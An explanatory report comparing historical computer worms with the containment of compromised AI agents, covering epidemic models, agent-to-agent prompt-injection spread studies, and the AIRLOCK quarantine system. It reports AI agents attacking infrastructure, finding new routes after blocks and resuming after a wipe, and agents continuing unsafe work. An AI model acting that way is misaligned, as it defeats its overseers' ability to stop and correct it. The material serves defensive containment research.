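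On each machine, Welchia looked for Blaster's program file and deleted it, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer, according to *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003). To find the next machine, it sent pings, short messages that check whether a computer is switched on.

Welchia's repairs were what a good administrator would have done, but thousands of infected machines sent pings at once and swamped the networks inside large organisations. Vincent Weafer of Symantec said that Welchia, which was apparently meant to clean up after Blaster, was keeping administrators from doing so. Patching against Blaster didn't keep Welchia out, since it could also enter through a separate flaw in Microsoft's web server.

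Welchia's best-known victim, the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, had never had Blaster. It was a single network with about 97,000 users at the time, and its antivirus software recognised Blaster. The Navy hadn't yet installed Microsoft's patch because previous patches had caused problems and it was still testing this one. "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you," a Navy captain said of this caution in Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003).

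The Welchia worm hit the Navy's computers at 3.05 p.m. on Monday, August 18, 2003. Symantec had no signature for it (the pattern antivirus software uses to recognise a worm) until that night, by which time it had infected thousands of machines. Web services on 50,000 PCs nearly stopped. On Tuesday afternoon, about a day after the worm struck, the Navy announced that it had contained it, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). The cure was also disruptive, as the help desk warned users that the update would restart their computers and that they might lose unsaved work.

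Accounts of the damage differ. *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (Weaver, 2003) relays a press report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. The Navy told IT World Canada that earlier statements that the network had gone offline were inaccurate, and Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports that users could still open the applications on their own desktops. The lower estimates seem safer to rely on, but they still describe a serious outage on a network that Blaster had not infected.

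The design of the Navy's network may have made the Welchia outbreak worse. Donelan (2003), in *Navy Marine Corps Internet hit*, guessed that the Navy had 100,000 users with identical software on one undivided network, but admitted having no inside knowledge of it. Welchia was well suited to such a network. Slides by the same engineer, *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks* (Donelan), show that the worm concentrated on addresses near the infected machine, so its traffic fell mostly on the organisation that already had it.

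Weaver called the episode the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That seems right, but it is less clear how far his verdict applies to AI systems that contain other AI systems. Welchia's author did not own the machines, could not see how much traffic a network could bear and had no way to stop the worm. The Navy had to contain Welchia itself. A company that uses a system to contain its own agents has the authority to do so and, if it has planned properly, can switch the system off. The system also doesn't need to break into anything or copy itself.

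The traffic problem could recur with AI systems, since monitoring takes a lot of resources even in normal times. During an incident, a containing system might start questioning every agent in the company, or rereading every log, when the network and the staff have the least spare capacity. A fixed limit on how much it can do at once would be an easy precaution. Welchia had no limit that helped the Navy, and a later version was not due to remove itself until 2004.

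### Witty: a way in through the security software

Welchia's author at least seems to have meant well. In March 2004 the Witty worm spread through security products from Internet Security Systems, including the BlackICE firewall. It appeared about a day after the flaw became public and infected most of the roughly 12,000 vulnerable machines in about 45 minutes. Between bursts of sending copies of itself, it overwrote random parts of each machine's hard disk until the machine crashed.

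The victims had installed security software to protect themselves. The flaw was in the code that inspected incoming traffic for signs of attack, so inspecting the worm's packet exposed the machine to infection. A machine without the software would have ignored the same packet.

An AI monitor is in a similar position because it has to read whatever the agent reads and writes, including text from an attacker. A containing system can also stop other systems, so an attacker who takes it over could do more with it than with an ordinary agent.

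Worms can also spread through products with few users. Witty's target had only 12,000 exposed users, and Code Red had infected thirty times as many machines, so an administrator might reasonably have thought the product too obscure for a worm.

### Conficker: containment without an end

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows PCs. Every day, each infected machine used a formula to generate a list of web addresses, then checked them for new instructions from the worm's authors. Researchers recovered the formula, so they could work out each day's list in advance.

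Microsoft, other companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed what became the Conficker Working Group. Its members registered or blocked the addresses the worm generated before its creators could use them, without having to find or repair any infected PCs. The early versions produced 250 addresses a day, but in 2009 the creators released a version that produced 50,000 a day across more than 100 top-level domains, including national ones. The group largely kept up, which took extensive cooperation between countries. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and the creators did get some software through.

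The effort mostly contained the worm but didn't remove it. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the worm's creators had apparently abandoned it. Donelan had noted in the slides about the 2003 worms that the number of infected machines never reaches zero, and that appeals by phone, email and press have little effect on whether home users repair their computers.

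Somebody therefore had to keep control of those addresses for years. A quarantine has to be maintained until the systems inside it are repaired, which can take much more work than setting it up. A company that cuts off a compromised agent's access but leaves its programs and accounts in place takes on a smaller version of the same commitment.

### WannaCry: a stop found by accident

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on Windows machines and demanding payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited.

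Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. He registered it, mainly to track infections. Each new copy of the worm checked the address before doing anything else and quit if it got a response, so the worm largely stopped spreading about seven hours after the outbreak began.

Nobody knows for certain why the check was there, but it made a very good off switch. Using it cost about ten dollars, required no access to the infected machines and took effect almost everywhere at once. It did not restore files the worm had already encrypted.

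It also had a dangerous default, which was to fail open. A copy of the worm that got no answer carried on. Some companies blocked the address because it looked malicious, which removed the protection from their own machines. For the same reason, defenders had to keep the address online while attackers tried to take it down. Control Room, by contrast, fails closed.

In England the attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The UK's National Audit Office found that the worm had not infected most of these trusts. Many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, without early central advice on whether they needed to. As with the Morris worm almost thirty years earlier, organisations disconnected systems before they knew what they would be cutting off.

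### How far the comparison holds

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 moved at something like Code Red's pace, taking hours to get from the first server to wide access. Slammer, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, was too fast for anyone to intervene. Even Control Room's limit of 35 seconds would have let Slammer grow to about seventeen times its size.

Doubling times can be misleading for AI agents, though. Early containment prevents nearly all of a worm's harm because a worm does harm mostly by making copies, but an agent can do its most serious harm in one action, without copying itself. The worm figures are a better guide to groups of agents that start sub-agents or move between servers than to a single agent with access to a database.

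Worms also depended on their targets running the same software, which let one flaw expose hundreds of thousands of machines. With AI agents, the shared weakness may be in the agents themselves, since copies of one model tend to respond to the same obstacle in the same way. If so, replacing a compromised agent with a fresh copy would leave the weakness in place, much as restarting a machine infected with Code Red removed the worm but not the flaw that let it in.

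Worms are a weaker guide to what happens after a block, because a worm has a fixed set of methods. Programmers at MIT and Berkeley analysed Morris's worm in less than two days, and defenders then knew what it could and could not do. The block on port 1434 kept working because Slammer had no other way to spread. An agent can look for another way, as OpenAI's agents did in July after the company rebuilt Artifactory. Blocking a single route will probably not stop a capable agent for long. This favours measures like Bostic's, which target something the agent needs whichever route it takes.

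A compromised agent with legitimate credentials is harder to filter out than a worm like Slammer. Slammer's packets looked like nothing else on the network, so a crude filter could block them without affecting other traffic. The freight company's invoice agent issues fraudulent refunds through the same system, and with the same key, as genuine ones, so a similarly crude filter would block both. There is no patch to install afterwards, because the agent didn't need a software flaw. The nearest equivalent is to reduce its permissions. But the company can revoke the credentials it issued to the agent, which isn't possible with a worm that came in through a software flaw.

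An agent usually depends on a model provider, and this difference from worms helps defenders most. A worm carried all its code and ran on its victims' machines, so nobody could stop every copy unless its author had built in a kill switch, as WannaCry's had. A provider can refuse an agent further output, but only if the model runs on the provider's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and against an agent built this way, defenders have much the same tools that network staff had against worms in 2003.

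## How fast must containment be?

A slow stop costs more the faster an incident is growing. If an incident spreads from one machine or agent to the next, an equation from epidemiology gives the cost. Researchers have used it for computer viruses since 1991, and it fits the early spread of both Code Red and Slammer:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that have the worm, and di/dt, on the left, is how fast that share is growing. The rate of spread, β (beta), is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per unit of time if all the others were still healthy. The last term, 1 − i, is the share still healthy. It slows growth as the worm spreads because more infection attempts reach machines that already have it.

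Suppose β is 2 per hour. With 1% of machines infected, the share grows by about 2 percentage points an hour (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). At 50% it grows at a rate of 50 points an hour, and at 99% the rate is back to about 2. A plot of the infected share against time is S-shaped. It is almost flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the top, where almost no machines are left to infect.

Early on, 1 − i is so close to 1 that it makes no difference, and the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ β, or about 21 minutes in this example. If a stop comes late during this phase, the delay multiplies the number of infected machines by

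2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

A delay of one doubling time doubles the damage. Three doubling times multiply it by 8, and ten by about a thousand.

### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

The Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds, so it would grow about 17-fold in 35 seconds, the limit for OpenAI's Control Room. The Code Red worm doubled about every 37 minutes, so it would take about two and a half hours to grow by the same factor, which is roughly OpenAI's delay on September 20.

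One stop is more than 250 times faster than the other, but each allows the same growth because the worms spread at different speeds. This comparison illustrates the effect of delay and does not describe how any AI incident spread. In September, a single agent was sending questions to a chatbot, and nothing was doubling.

The figure of 17 is also rough, because the doubling time is part of an exponent, so a small error in it can change the result considerably. The Slammer study by Moore and colleagues gives the doubling time a margin of error of one second either way, so the result for a 35-second delay could range from about 13 to about 25.

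The formula stops working once a worm has infected a large part of its targets. Slammer infected 75,000 machines. Growing from one machine to that many takes about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes at the worm's initial pace. After that, another hour's delay adds almost no infections because few healthy machines are left to infect.

### The reaction times needed to contain Code Red

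In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to act against a worm like Code Red. They varied the reaction time, the containment strategy and how much of the internet took part in the blocking.

Their reaction time covers detecting the worm, notifying every participant, and switching on the block. It is therefore longer than the alert-to-stop time, which begins only when a monitor has noticed something.

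Defenders can try to contain a worm by blocking infected addresses or by filtering content. To block addresses, they keep a list of infected machines and drop all traffic from them. They don't have to understand the worm, but the list needs a new entry for every infection, and a wrong entry cuts off a healthy machine. To filter content, they drop any message that contains the worm's recognisable text, whoever sent it. Somebody first has to identify that text, but one description then works against every copy.

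The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. In the first round of tests, every machine took part in the defence and received each warning at the same moment, which is the best case for a defender.

The researchers ran at least 100 outbreaks for each setting and measured the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours, which they estimated was the least time specialists would need to prepare a cure. They judged each defence by the 95th percentile, the level that only 5 outbreaks in 100 exceed, because a worm that by chance spreads unusually fast early on stays ahead. Four hours into an outbreak with no defence, the average share infected was 55%, but the 95th percentile was 80%. They counted a worm as fully contained if it infected at most 1% of the vulnerable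 machines.

Blocking addresses achieved this with any reaction time under 20 minutes. Filtering by content allowed 2 hours.

The 20 minutes follows from β. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second took about 20 minutes to hit one. If defenders block an infected machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. If they are slower, it infects more than one other on average, and the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine, even though defenders block each infected machine at some point.

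Filtering has no such threshold. The worm spreads freely until the filter is on and then stops everywhere at once, so defenders only have to turn it on before infections start to rise steeply.

By the same arithmetic, the simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes and the real Code Red about every 37, so defenders would probably have had more time to contain the real worm.

Faster worms left much less time to react. At 100 tries a second, address blocking had to start within 3 minutes to hold the worm to 10% of machines, and filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 tries a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. Slammer was close to this last case because it averaged about 4,000 tries a second per machine early on but had only about a fifth as many targets.

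Quarantining compromised AI agents one at a time is the equivalent of blocking addresses. The containing system has to stop each agent before it compromises, on average, one more. Blocking whatever the agents are passing to each other, or withdrawing a model they all share, is the equivalent of filtering. This requires one decision, and the system has more time to make it. But Moore and colleagues warn that if a worm changes its form with every copy, filtering does no better than blocking addresses. Agents that pass something on in their own words also change its form, even if they don't intend to.

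### Speed without coverage

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everybody takes part. They used a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak, with 11,582 separately run networks, and placed 338,652 of the computers the worm had infected on it. They kept the content filter and the 2-hour reaction time, which had fully contained the worm in the ideal case.

When 75% of the 11,582 networks had filters at the edges of their customer networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of its targets. Filters at the largest internet providers worked far better because so much traffic crosses their equipment. Filters at the ten largest could intercept almost 90% of the paths between infected and vulnerable machines, and filters at the 40 largest kept the worm to less than 5% of its targets.

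Against faster worms, reacting quickly did not make up for gaps in coverage. Even with the 100 largest providers filtering, which covers about 99% of paths, a worm that made 100 tries a second infected at least 18% of machines. Reacting in under one second did not prevent this, because the worm kept spreading along the unfiltered paths. If defenders close 99% of paths, a worm 100 times as fast can spread through the remaining 1% about as quickly as the slower worm would through all of them.

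A company that buys a faster containing system should first check which agents it covers. A faster stop command would not have reached the little-used model version that OpenAI overlooked in July.

### Slowing the spread to buy time

Defenders can also lengthen the doubling time. In the formula, doubling it helps exactly as much as halving the delay.

*A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* (Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, 2004) combined the two approaches in a simulation of 100 small networks, each with ten machines and its own gateway. The gateways let each machine contact at most ten outside addresses per unit of time and dropped the rest of its traffic to new addresses. They also warned one another of suspicious traffic and started filtering once they had enough warnings. Requiring more than one warning gave some protection against false alarms but delayed filtering.

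The paper reports 600 simulations. Against a fast worm that picked addresses at random, alert-sharing alone locked the networks down only after the worm had infected 80% of the machines. The rate limit alone slowed the worm but didn't stop it. Together, the two defenses kept the worm from gaining a significant foothold, because the rate limit slowed it long enough for the gateways to detect the attack from their shared alerts.

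At medium speed, however, alert-sharing worked slightly better without the rate limit, because the gateways had to detect attacks to stay on alert and the limit hid some of them. The limit also did nothing against a worm slow enough to stay within it, and very little against one that mostly attacked machines behind the same gateway. The simulated gateways never missed an attack, so real ones would do worse.

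The freight company could use the same combination. It could cap its invoice agent at, for example, five refunds a minute and a few dozen customer records an hour. The cap needs no judgement and is always on, so it works before any alert. If the agent is compromised, the person or system deciding how to respond has more time. The company would have to set the cap above the agent's legitimate activity on its busiest night, and a patient attacker could stay under it.

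### Do AI agents infect one another?

The equation applies only if one agent can send another something that makes the recipient pass it on too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) recounts that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi produced this in 2025 in simulations with AI assistants that handle email. Several experiments in 2026 measured how many hops, or steps from one agent to the next, such spread lasts.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested private assistants that could not message each other and were connected only by the files their simulated users exchanged. In groups of 3 to 12 users, each outbreak began with one contaminated file. The infection reached a fourth assistant in the chain in 24% of runs with the most resistant of four models and in 76% with the least resistant. In groups of 30, which started with three contaminated files, chains reached eight assistants.

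*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary messages between pairs of agents that kept their files but forgot each conversation when it ended. It followed chains for up to ten hops, and its best examples spread about as well at the end as near the beginning. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested personal assistants that shared message channels. It followed 90 chains for up to five hops, and they averaged 3.0 to 4.8 hops, depending on the route.

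The conditions for spread were fairly demanding. The agents needed files or memory that persisted between sessions. In the main *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments, they also needed permission to contact an outside service run by the attacker. In a smaller test without that service, on a different model, 30% of runs reached a second assistant and only 5% reached a fourth. Finding an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models, took 4,002 trial jobs, although a determined attacker could run that many.

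Susceptibility also varied widely between models. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents spread the infection less when they had a task to do, mostly because they got distracted and forgot about it. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions gave near-total immunity, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. Messages alone did not spread on a simulated social network. The researchers also found several attempts on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but none spread very successfully.

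Most of the experiments measured spread in simulated steps, so its speed in minutes is largely unknown. A single transfer can be quick. In a log printed in *AgentWorm*, an agent changed its own settings 25 seconds after the infected message arrived and passed the message on about 90 seconds later, when a newcomer joined the channel.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closest to providing a growth curve. Each assistant infected early infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. But the total rose in roughly a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, instead of accelerating as a worm outbreak does, because an assistant could catch the infection only when its user gave it a contaminated file. At that rate, a ten-step delay in containment means about five more infected assistants, whether it comes early or late. The study's design explains some of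 this, since it allowed at most eight tasks per step across the whole group. Agents that message each other without waiting for people could spread an infection much faster.

More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. How soon the containing system stops the few agents whose work everybody reads may therefore matter more than how quickly it stops agents on average.

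### When cleaned agents catch it again

*AgentWorm* also projects what would happen among 40,000 agents if operators kept cleaning infected ones but left them able to catch the same thing again. This adds a term to the equation:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

Here γ (gamma) is the rate at which operators clean infected agents. The infection can now settle where new infections balance the cleaning, with a fraction 1 − γ/β of agents infected, rather than having to reach every agent or die out.

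If each agent interacts with five others per cycle and operators clean half of the infected agents each cycle, 37% to 58% of agents remain infected, depending on the model. By the same formula, operators would have to clean two-thirds to four-fifths of infected agents each cycle to end the outbreak.

These figures are projections and probably too pessimistic, since they assume that any agent is equally likely to meet any other and that nobody changes the agents' defences. Even so, a containing system that stops an agent quickly but restarts it unrepaired has to keep stopping and restarting it indefinitely.

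Isolation can work where repeated cleaning doesn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of agent. An infection would die out within either kind alone, but each kind keeps reinfecting the other, so every generation of infections is 1.092 times the size of the last. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store between sessions cuts this growth factor to 0.381, so the outbreak shrinks by more than half each generation. Matsuoka invented the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, but the example does show that connecting two groups of agents may be unsafe even if each group looks safe separately.

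### What happened in July is still unclear

OpenAI's July incident is the obvious real case to check for spread between agents. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has established how so many agents came to use the same board. They may have told each other where it was, found it independently, or learned of it from something in their shared tasks.

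If the behaviour spread from agent to agent, as in an epidemic, stopping the first few early would have prevented most of the later cases. But if each agent arrived at it separately, because each ran on the same model and faced the same impossible task, stopping one would not have affected the others. The incident could have grown just as fast in either case.

Wu and colleagues at Tencent found that agents can be much more likely to continue misconduct than to start it. In 20 test scenarios, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% when the researchers gave them another agent's unsafe work to continue. The researchers had produced that unsafe work with a deliberately altered model and inserted it themselves, so the test covers only one step in the spread of misconduct between agents, and they say they have not demonstrated an outbreak. Still, if real agents behave like this,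 a containment system should stop the first compromised agent in a group very quickly, even if compromises are rare.

### What an AI decision-maker speeds up

On September 20, an AI system with the authority to decide, and Control Room to enforce its decision, could have cut the time between the alert and the stop from 152 minutes to about one minute, though it could not have shortened the roughly 12 minutes before the alert.

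The benefit of a faster decision depends on how quickly the incident spreads. If something had been spreading at Code Red's pace from the first query, it would have grown about 22-fold by the time staff stopped the run, compared with roughly 30% with an AI decision-maker. At Slammer's pace, it would have infected almost everything in the 12 minutes before the alert, so a faster decision would have made almost no difference.

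The benefit is therefore greatest for incidents that grow over minutes or hours. In the simulations of Code Red, defenders who blocked addresses had 20 minutes, which might be enough for an engineer already looking at the screen. Against a worm ten times as fast, they had 3 minutes, about as long as someone at OpenAI took just to acknowledge the September alert.

A rule written in advance can decide at least as quickly as an AI system. So can a policy of briefly isolating agents on suspicion, though this disrupts some healthy ones. The AI system is worth adding where an alert is too ambiguous for a rule and would otherwise wait for a person.

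Enforcement takes the same amount of time no matter who makes the decision. Control Room takes up to 35 seconds, and the time to revoke an agent's keys at an outside bank or email provider depends on that provider.

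## How far must a quarantine reach once other agents have used the bad output?

Agents that have read a compromised agent's output can prolong the incident by acting on that output after the compromised agent has stopped. At the freight company, a reporting agent copies the invoice agent's false refunds from the night's ledger into the accounts, which a payments agent uses to decide which suppliers to pay. Neither agent is compromised and both stay within their permissions, but they will still cause wrong payments at 3 a.m. after the invoice agent is stopped at 2.41.

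Stopping every agent would prevent them, but it would halt the agents that book lorries and answer drivers, even though those agents never touched the ledger. It also may not end the incident, since OpenAI's agents were active again within two days of the July wipe.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one plausible but outdated claim in groups of agents built with six common frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on it, even in some groups with a reviewer. In one framework, an error that began with the supervising agent reached the whole group, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of it.

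Errors don't always spread like this. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of three agents, and a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. An agent that reads a mistake may correct it, but a containing system has no time to check which agents did.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, measured how badly simple responses perform. They planted faults in groups of agents connected by A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, and triggered each response with the same alert. Cancelling the faulty agent prevented all further harmful actions in only 12 of 42 runs, and blocking its output did so in none. Cancelling everything worked in all 42 but preserved none of the healthy work that was at risk. Restarting everything from a state saved before the fault, using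 the agent workflow framework LangGraph, also worked, but only 16% of the healthy work survived without being redone, and the rerun repeated actions in the outside world. The paper proposes AIRLOCK, which is intended as a middle course between these responses.

### Permissions and the record of who read what

AIRLOCK runs on EdgeCitadel, which arranges agents in a tree. When a parent agent gives a task to a child, the child receives only permissions that the parent's task has and that the administrator allows for that child, so permissions never grow on the way down. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that, in a similar design, an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do no more damage than the permissions and budget at that point in the chain allow.

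Agents in EdgeCitadel never hold the passwords to outside devices. For every message, file or external action, an agent must send a request to a supervising program on its machine, which checks the agent's permission and logs the request before passing anything on. The program can also pause a task, hold back a message or scheduled action, or withdraw a permission.

Narrowing permissions doesn't solve the freight company's problem, because the payments agent is supposed to pay suppliers. AIRLOCK therefore also keeps a provenance record, which shows where each piece of work came from. A central coordinator combines the logs from all the machines into a graph, with an arrow from each output to any work that used it. It also adds arrows between successive turns of a conversation, because an agent carries its memory from one turn to the next.

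When an alert names a bad output, the coordinator follows the arrows forward and marks work as tainted according to this rule:

taint(v) if v ∈ X₀, or if some u → v has taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

Here v is the piece of work being checked, and X₀ is whatever the alert named as the source. The arrow u → v means that v used u, and the two times are when u became tainted and when v used it. So v is tainted if it is the source or if it used something that was already tainted. The reporting agent's work is clean if it read the ledger at 2.30, before the false refunds went in, but if it read the ledger at 2.45, its work is tainted, and so is the work of any agent that uses its report.

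AIRLOCK's default response is full quarantine. The coordinator pauses all tainted work still running, withdraws that work's ability to act on the outside world, and holds its outputs and pending actions. At the freight company, this would halt the reporting and payments agents without affecting the lorry bookings.

### The cheapest set of switches

Full quarantine can still stop more than it needs to. Suppose the reporting agent can file accounts with the bank, email the finance director, and answer staff questions about deliveries. The company has listed the first two as protected actions, meaning that they must never result from tainted work. Pausing the agent would prevent both but lose, say, 6 units of useful work, mostly answers to staff questions. Withdrawing its permission to file accounts would lose 1 unit, and withdrawing its email permission would lose 2. Withdrawing both permissions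 would therefore lose only 3 units and protect the company just as well.

AIRLOCK's finer option makes this choice for the whole system. The coordinator draws a map of the work now in progress and everything it could do next, then looks for the cheapest set of switches that leaves no route from tainted work to a protected action. This is a minimum cut:

minimise Σ c(a) over all a in C, so that no path leads from s to t in G ∖ ⋃ R̂(a)

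- C is the set of switches that the coordinator chooses, and a is any one of them.
- c(a) is the estimated cost of using switch a, in healthy work lost. Σ adds up these costs.
- G is the map of live work.
- s is a starting point joined to all tainted work, and t is an end point joined to every protected action.
- R̂(a) is the set of connections that switch a can cut in time. The symbol ⋃ combines these sets for all the chosen switches, and ∖ removes them from the map.

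The words "in time" need a formula of their own:

R̂(a) = { e ∈ R(a) : t_now + β + L(σ(a)) < d(e) }

R(a) is the set of all connections that the switch cuts, whether or not it cuts them in time, and e is one of those connections. t_now is the current time, and β is an allowance for planning, which Zhan and colleagues set at 50 milliseconds. σ(a) is the machine that has to carry out the command, and L(σ(a)) is the longest the command should take to work there, normally 400 milliseconds. d(e) is the earliest time anything could pass along e.

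The coordinator can therefore rely on a switch only if nothing can use the connection it blocks for another 450 milliseconds. Suppose the reporting agent will send its figures to the payments agent in 300 milliseconds, and the payments agent will pay a supplier two seconds later. A switch that blocks the figures would take effect too late, so the coordinator has to cut the connection to the bank instead. If it ignored the timing, it might choose that switch because it would cause less disruption, and wrongly treat the payment as stopped.

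A stop command can come too late even if it is acknowledged. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that a cancellation can race with an action finishing on another machine, and that an operation already prepared may still go through after its access token has been revoked. AIRLOCK addresses this by rechecking permissions at the moment an action takes effect.

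Finding the set of switches with the lowest total penalty can take impractically long, because one switch may cut many connections and different switches may overlap. The problem is easy when the switches at each agent are nested, as when pausing an agent does everything that withdrawing one of its permissions would do. The coordinator can then use a result that Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956. If each switch's penalty is treated as the width of a pipe, the lowest total penalty for a cut equals the largest flow that the pipes can carry from s to t. Computing that flow took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

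The agents keep working while the coordinator calculates, so the coordinator releases nothing until it has confirmed the cut. It sends the chosen switches and, where time is short, temporarily holds more than it expects to need. Once every machine has confirmed its switches and the logs up to that point have arrived, it updates the map and lifts the holds that turned out to be unnecessary. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted work can carry out a protected action after this confirmation.

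### A corrupted schedule in a smart home

The main worked example has three agents. A planner writes a schedule for the devices in a home. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and sometimes turns a desk lamp on or off. An automation agent controls two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

The planner's schedule contains a corrupted entry. In the late-alert version, the alert arrives 15 seconds after the assistant starts work, by which time the bad entry is in the assistant's memory. In a typical run, seven tainted lamp commands have already gone through. The next comes 7.6 seconds later, so there is time to act, but the assistant hasn't issued it yet and there is nothing to cancel. The averages over five runs for each response were:

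| Response to the late alert | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers to users | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the bad schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AIRLOCK, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule made no difference because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the team protected the lamp but shut down the assistant. Both versions of AIRLOCK protected the lamp and kept all 10 automation commands.

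This example is less favourable to AIRLOCK than it first appears. Full quarantine also halted the assistant, so it had the same result as stopping the team. The minimum cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp, so the assistant kept answering users, but every answer was tainted. The rules allowed this because the researchers had not listed answers as protected actions. Users who rely on those answers might prefer to have the assistant switched off.

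When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule was the simplest response and the best. It kept all 45 answers correct, whereas AIRLOCK averaged 9, because in four runs out of five its hold took effect just after the assistant had read the bad entry. This happened partly because the system gave some value to tainted answers. In a simulation that gave them none, the minimum cut blocked the schedule in time in all 120 runs. A company could also use a fixed rule to block the output named in an alert immediately, and trace its readers afterwards.

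### Results across many runs

Zhan and colleagues report 1,832 runs on networked test machines, 161 in a physical smart home with language models, and 24,266 in simulation. The main comparison tested each response in 54 runs of seven-agent workflows. A run counted as clean if no tainted work carried out a protected action after the alert.

| Response | Clean runs, of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
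|---|---|---|
| Block the bad output | 3 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task planned downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK, minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping the team did much worse here than in the smart home because the bad output often spread to other teams. Tracing what agents had actually read worked every time, and it had less overhead than tracing what the plan said they might read.

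The minimum cut's advantage over full quarantine is less certain than it appears from the medians. In matched runs, the cut kept 4.3 percentage points more work on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cut also needed about twice as many control messages. A simpler method, which repeatedly picks the switch that cuts the most for its cost, did about as well as calculating the minimum cut exactly.

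In 10 runs where tainted agents kept starting new tasks and taking unplanned actions, the cut kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%. But all 10 used the same workflow. In 1,860 simulated runs with this kind of spread, the cut kept 0.76 points less work than full quarantine and was clean slightly more often. Full quarantine looks like the sensible default, with the cut reserved for services that are expensive to interrupt.

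The physical smart home contained one such service. Language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and an assistant answered questions about the day's bookings. The researchers corrupted one booking, and the model that read it treated it as correct in every run. Without containment, those errors led to wrong lamp commands and announcements. Both versions of AIRLOCK stopped all of these commands and announcements after the alert. When the corruption began with the top planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer every question correctly except the one about the corrupted room. The assistant was still useful here because the bad booking did not affect its other answers.

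The system was also fast in the main tests, with half of the confirmations arriving within 0.18 seconds of the alert and nine-tenths within 0.55 seconds. Commands to the busiest machine sometimes took longer than the estimated 400 milliseconds, up to 2.3 seconds. When the researchers deliberately added four seconds of delay, confirmation took about six seconds, but the cut still stopped every tainted action. A version that ignored the time condition let one tainted action through in 12 runs. The condition is meant to prevent that failure, but one case is weak evidence of how often it matters.

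A minimum cut may be less useful inside a single agent. *PACE* (2026) applies the same mathematics to the steps that lead up to one tool call and warns that the best cut isn't necessarily useful. When the model itself chose the call, there is rarely a cut with a lower weight than cutting the call.

### Reading is not the same as being influenced

AIRLOCK assumes that an agent used everything it received unless the agent declares otherwise. It is therefore unlikely to miss a tainted agent but can easily mark a healthy one as tainted. In a trial with three coding assistants revising a document, a faulty copy of the file store gave one of them an old version three times. AIRLOCK marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as tainted. It also marked agents that read the bad text to repair it, and a false alarm would spread in the same way.

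*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for marking data by its origin in AI agent systems, traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work in computer security. Marks tend to accumulate, a well-known effect called "label creep". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of 5 to 20 agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Fewer steps carried a mark when agents could talk directly instead of through intermediaries, when there were more agents, and when a few of them handled all the sensitive tools. No layout prevented the creep, so operators also need a safe way to remove marks.

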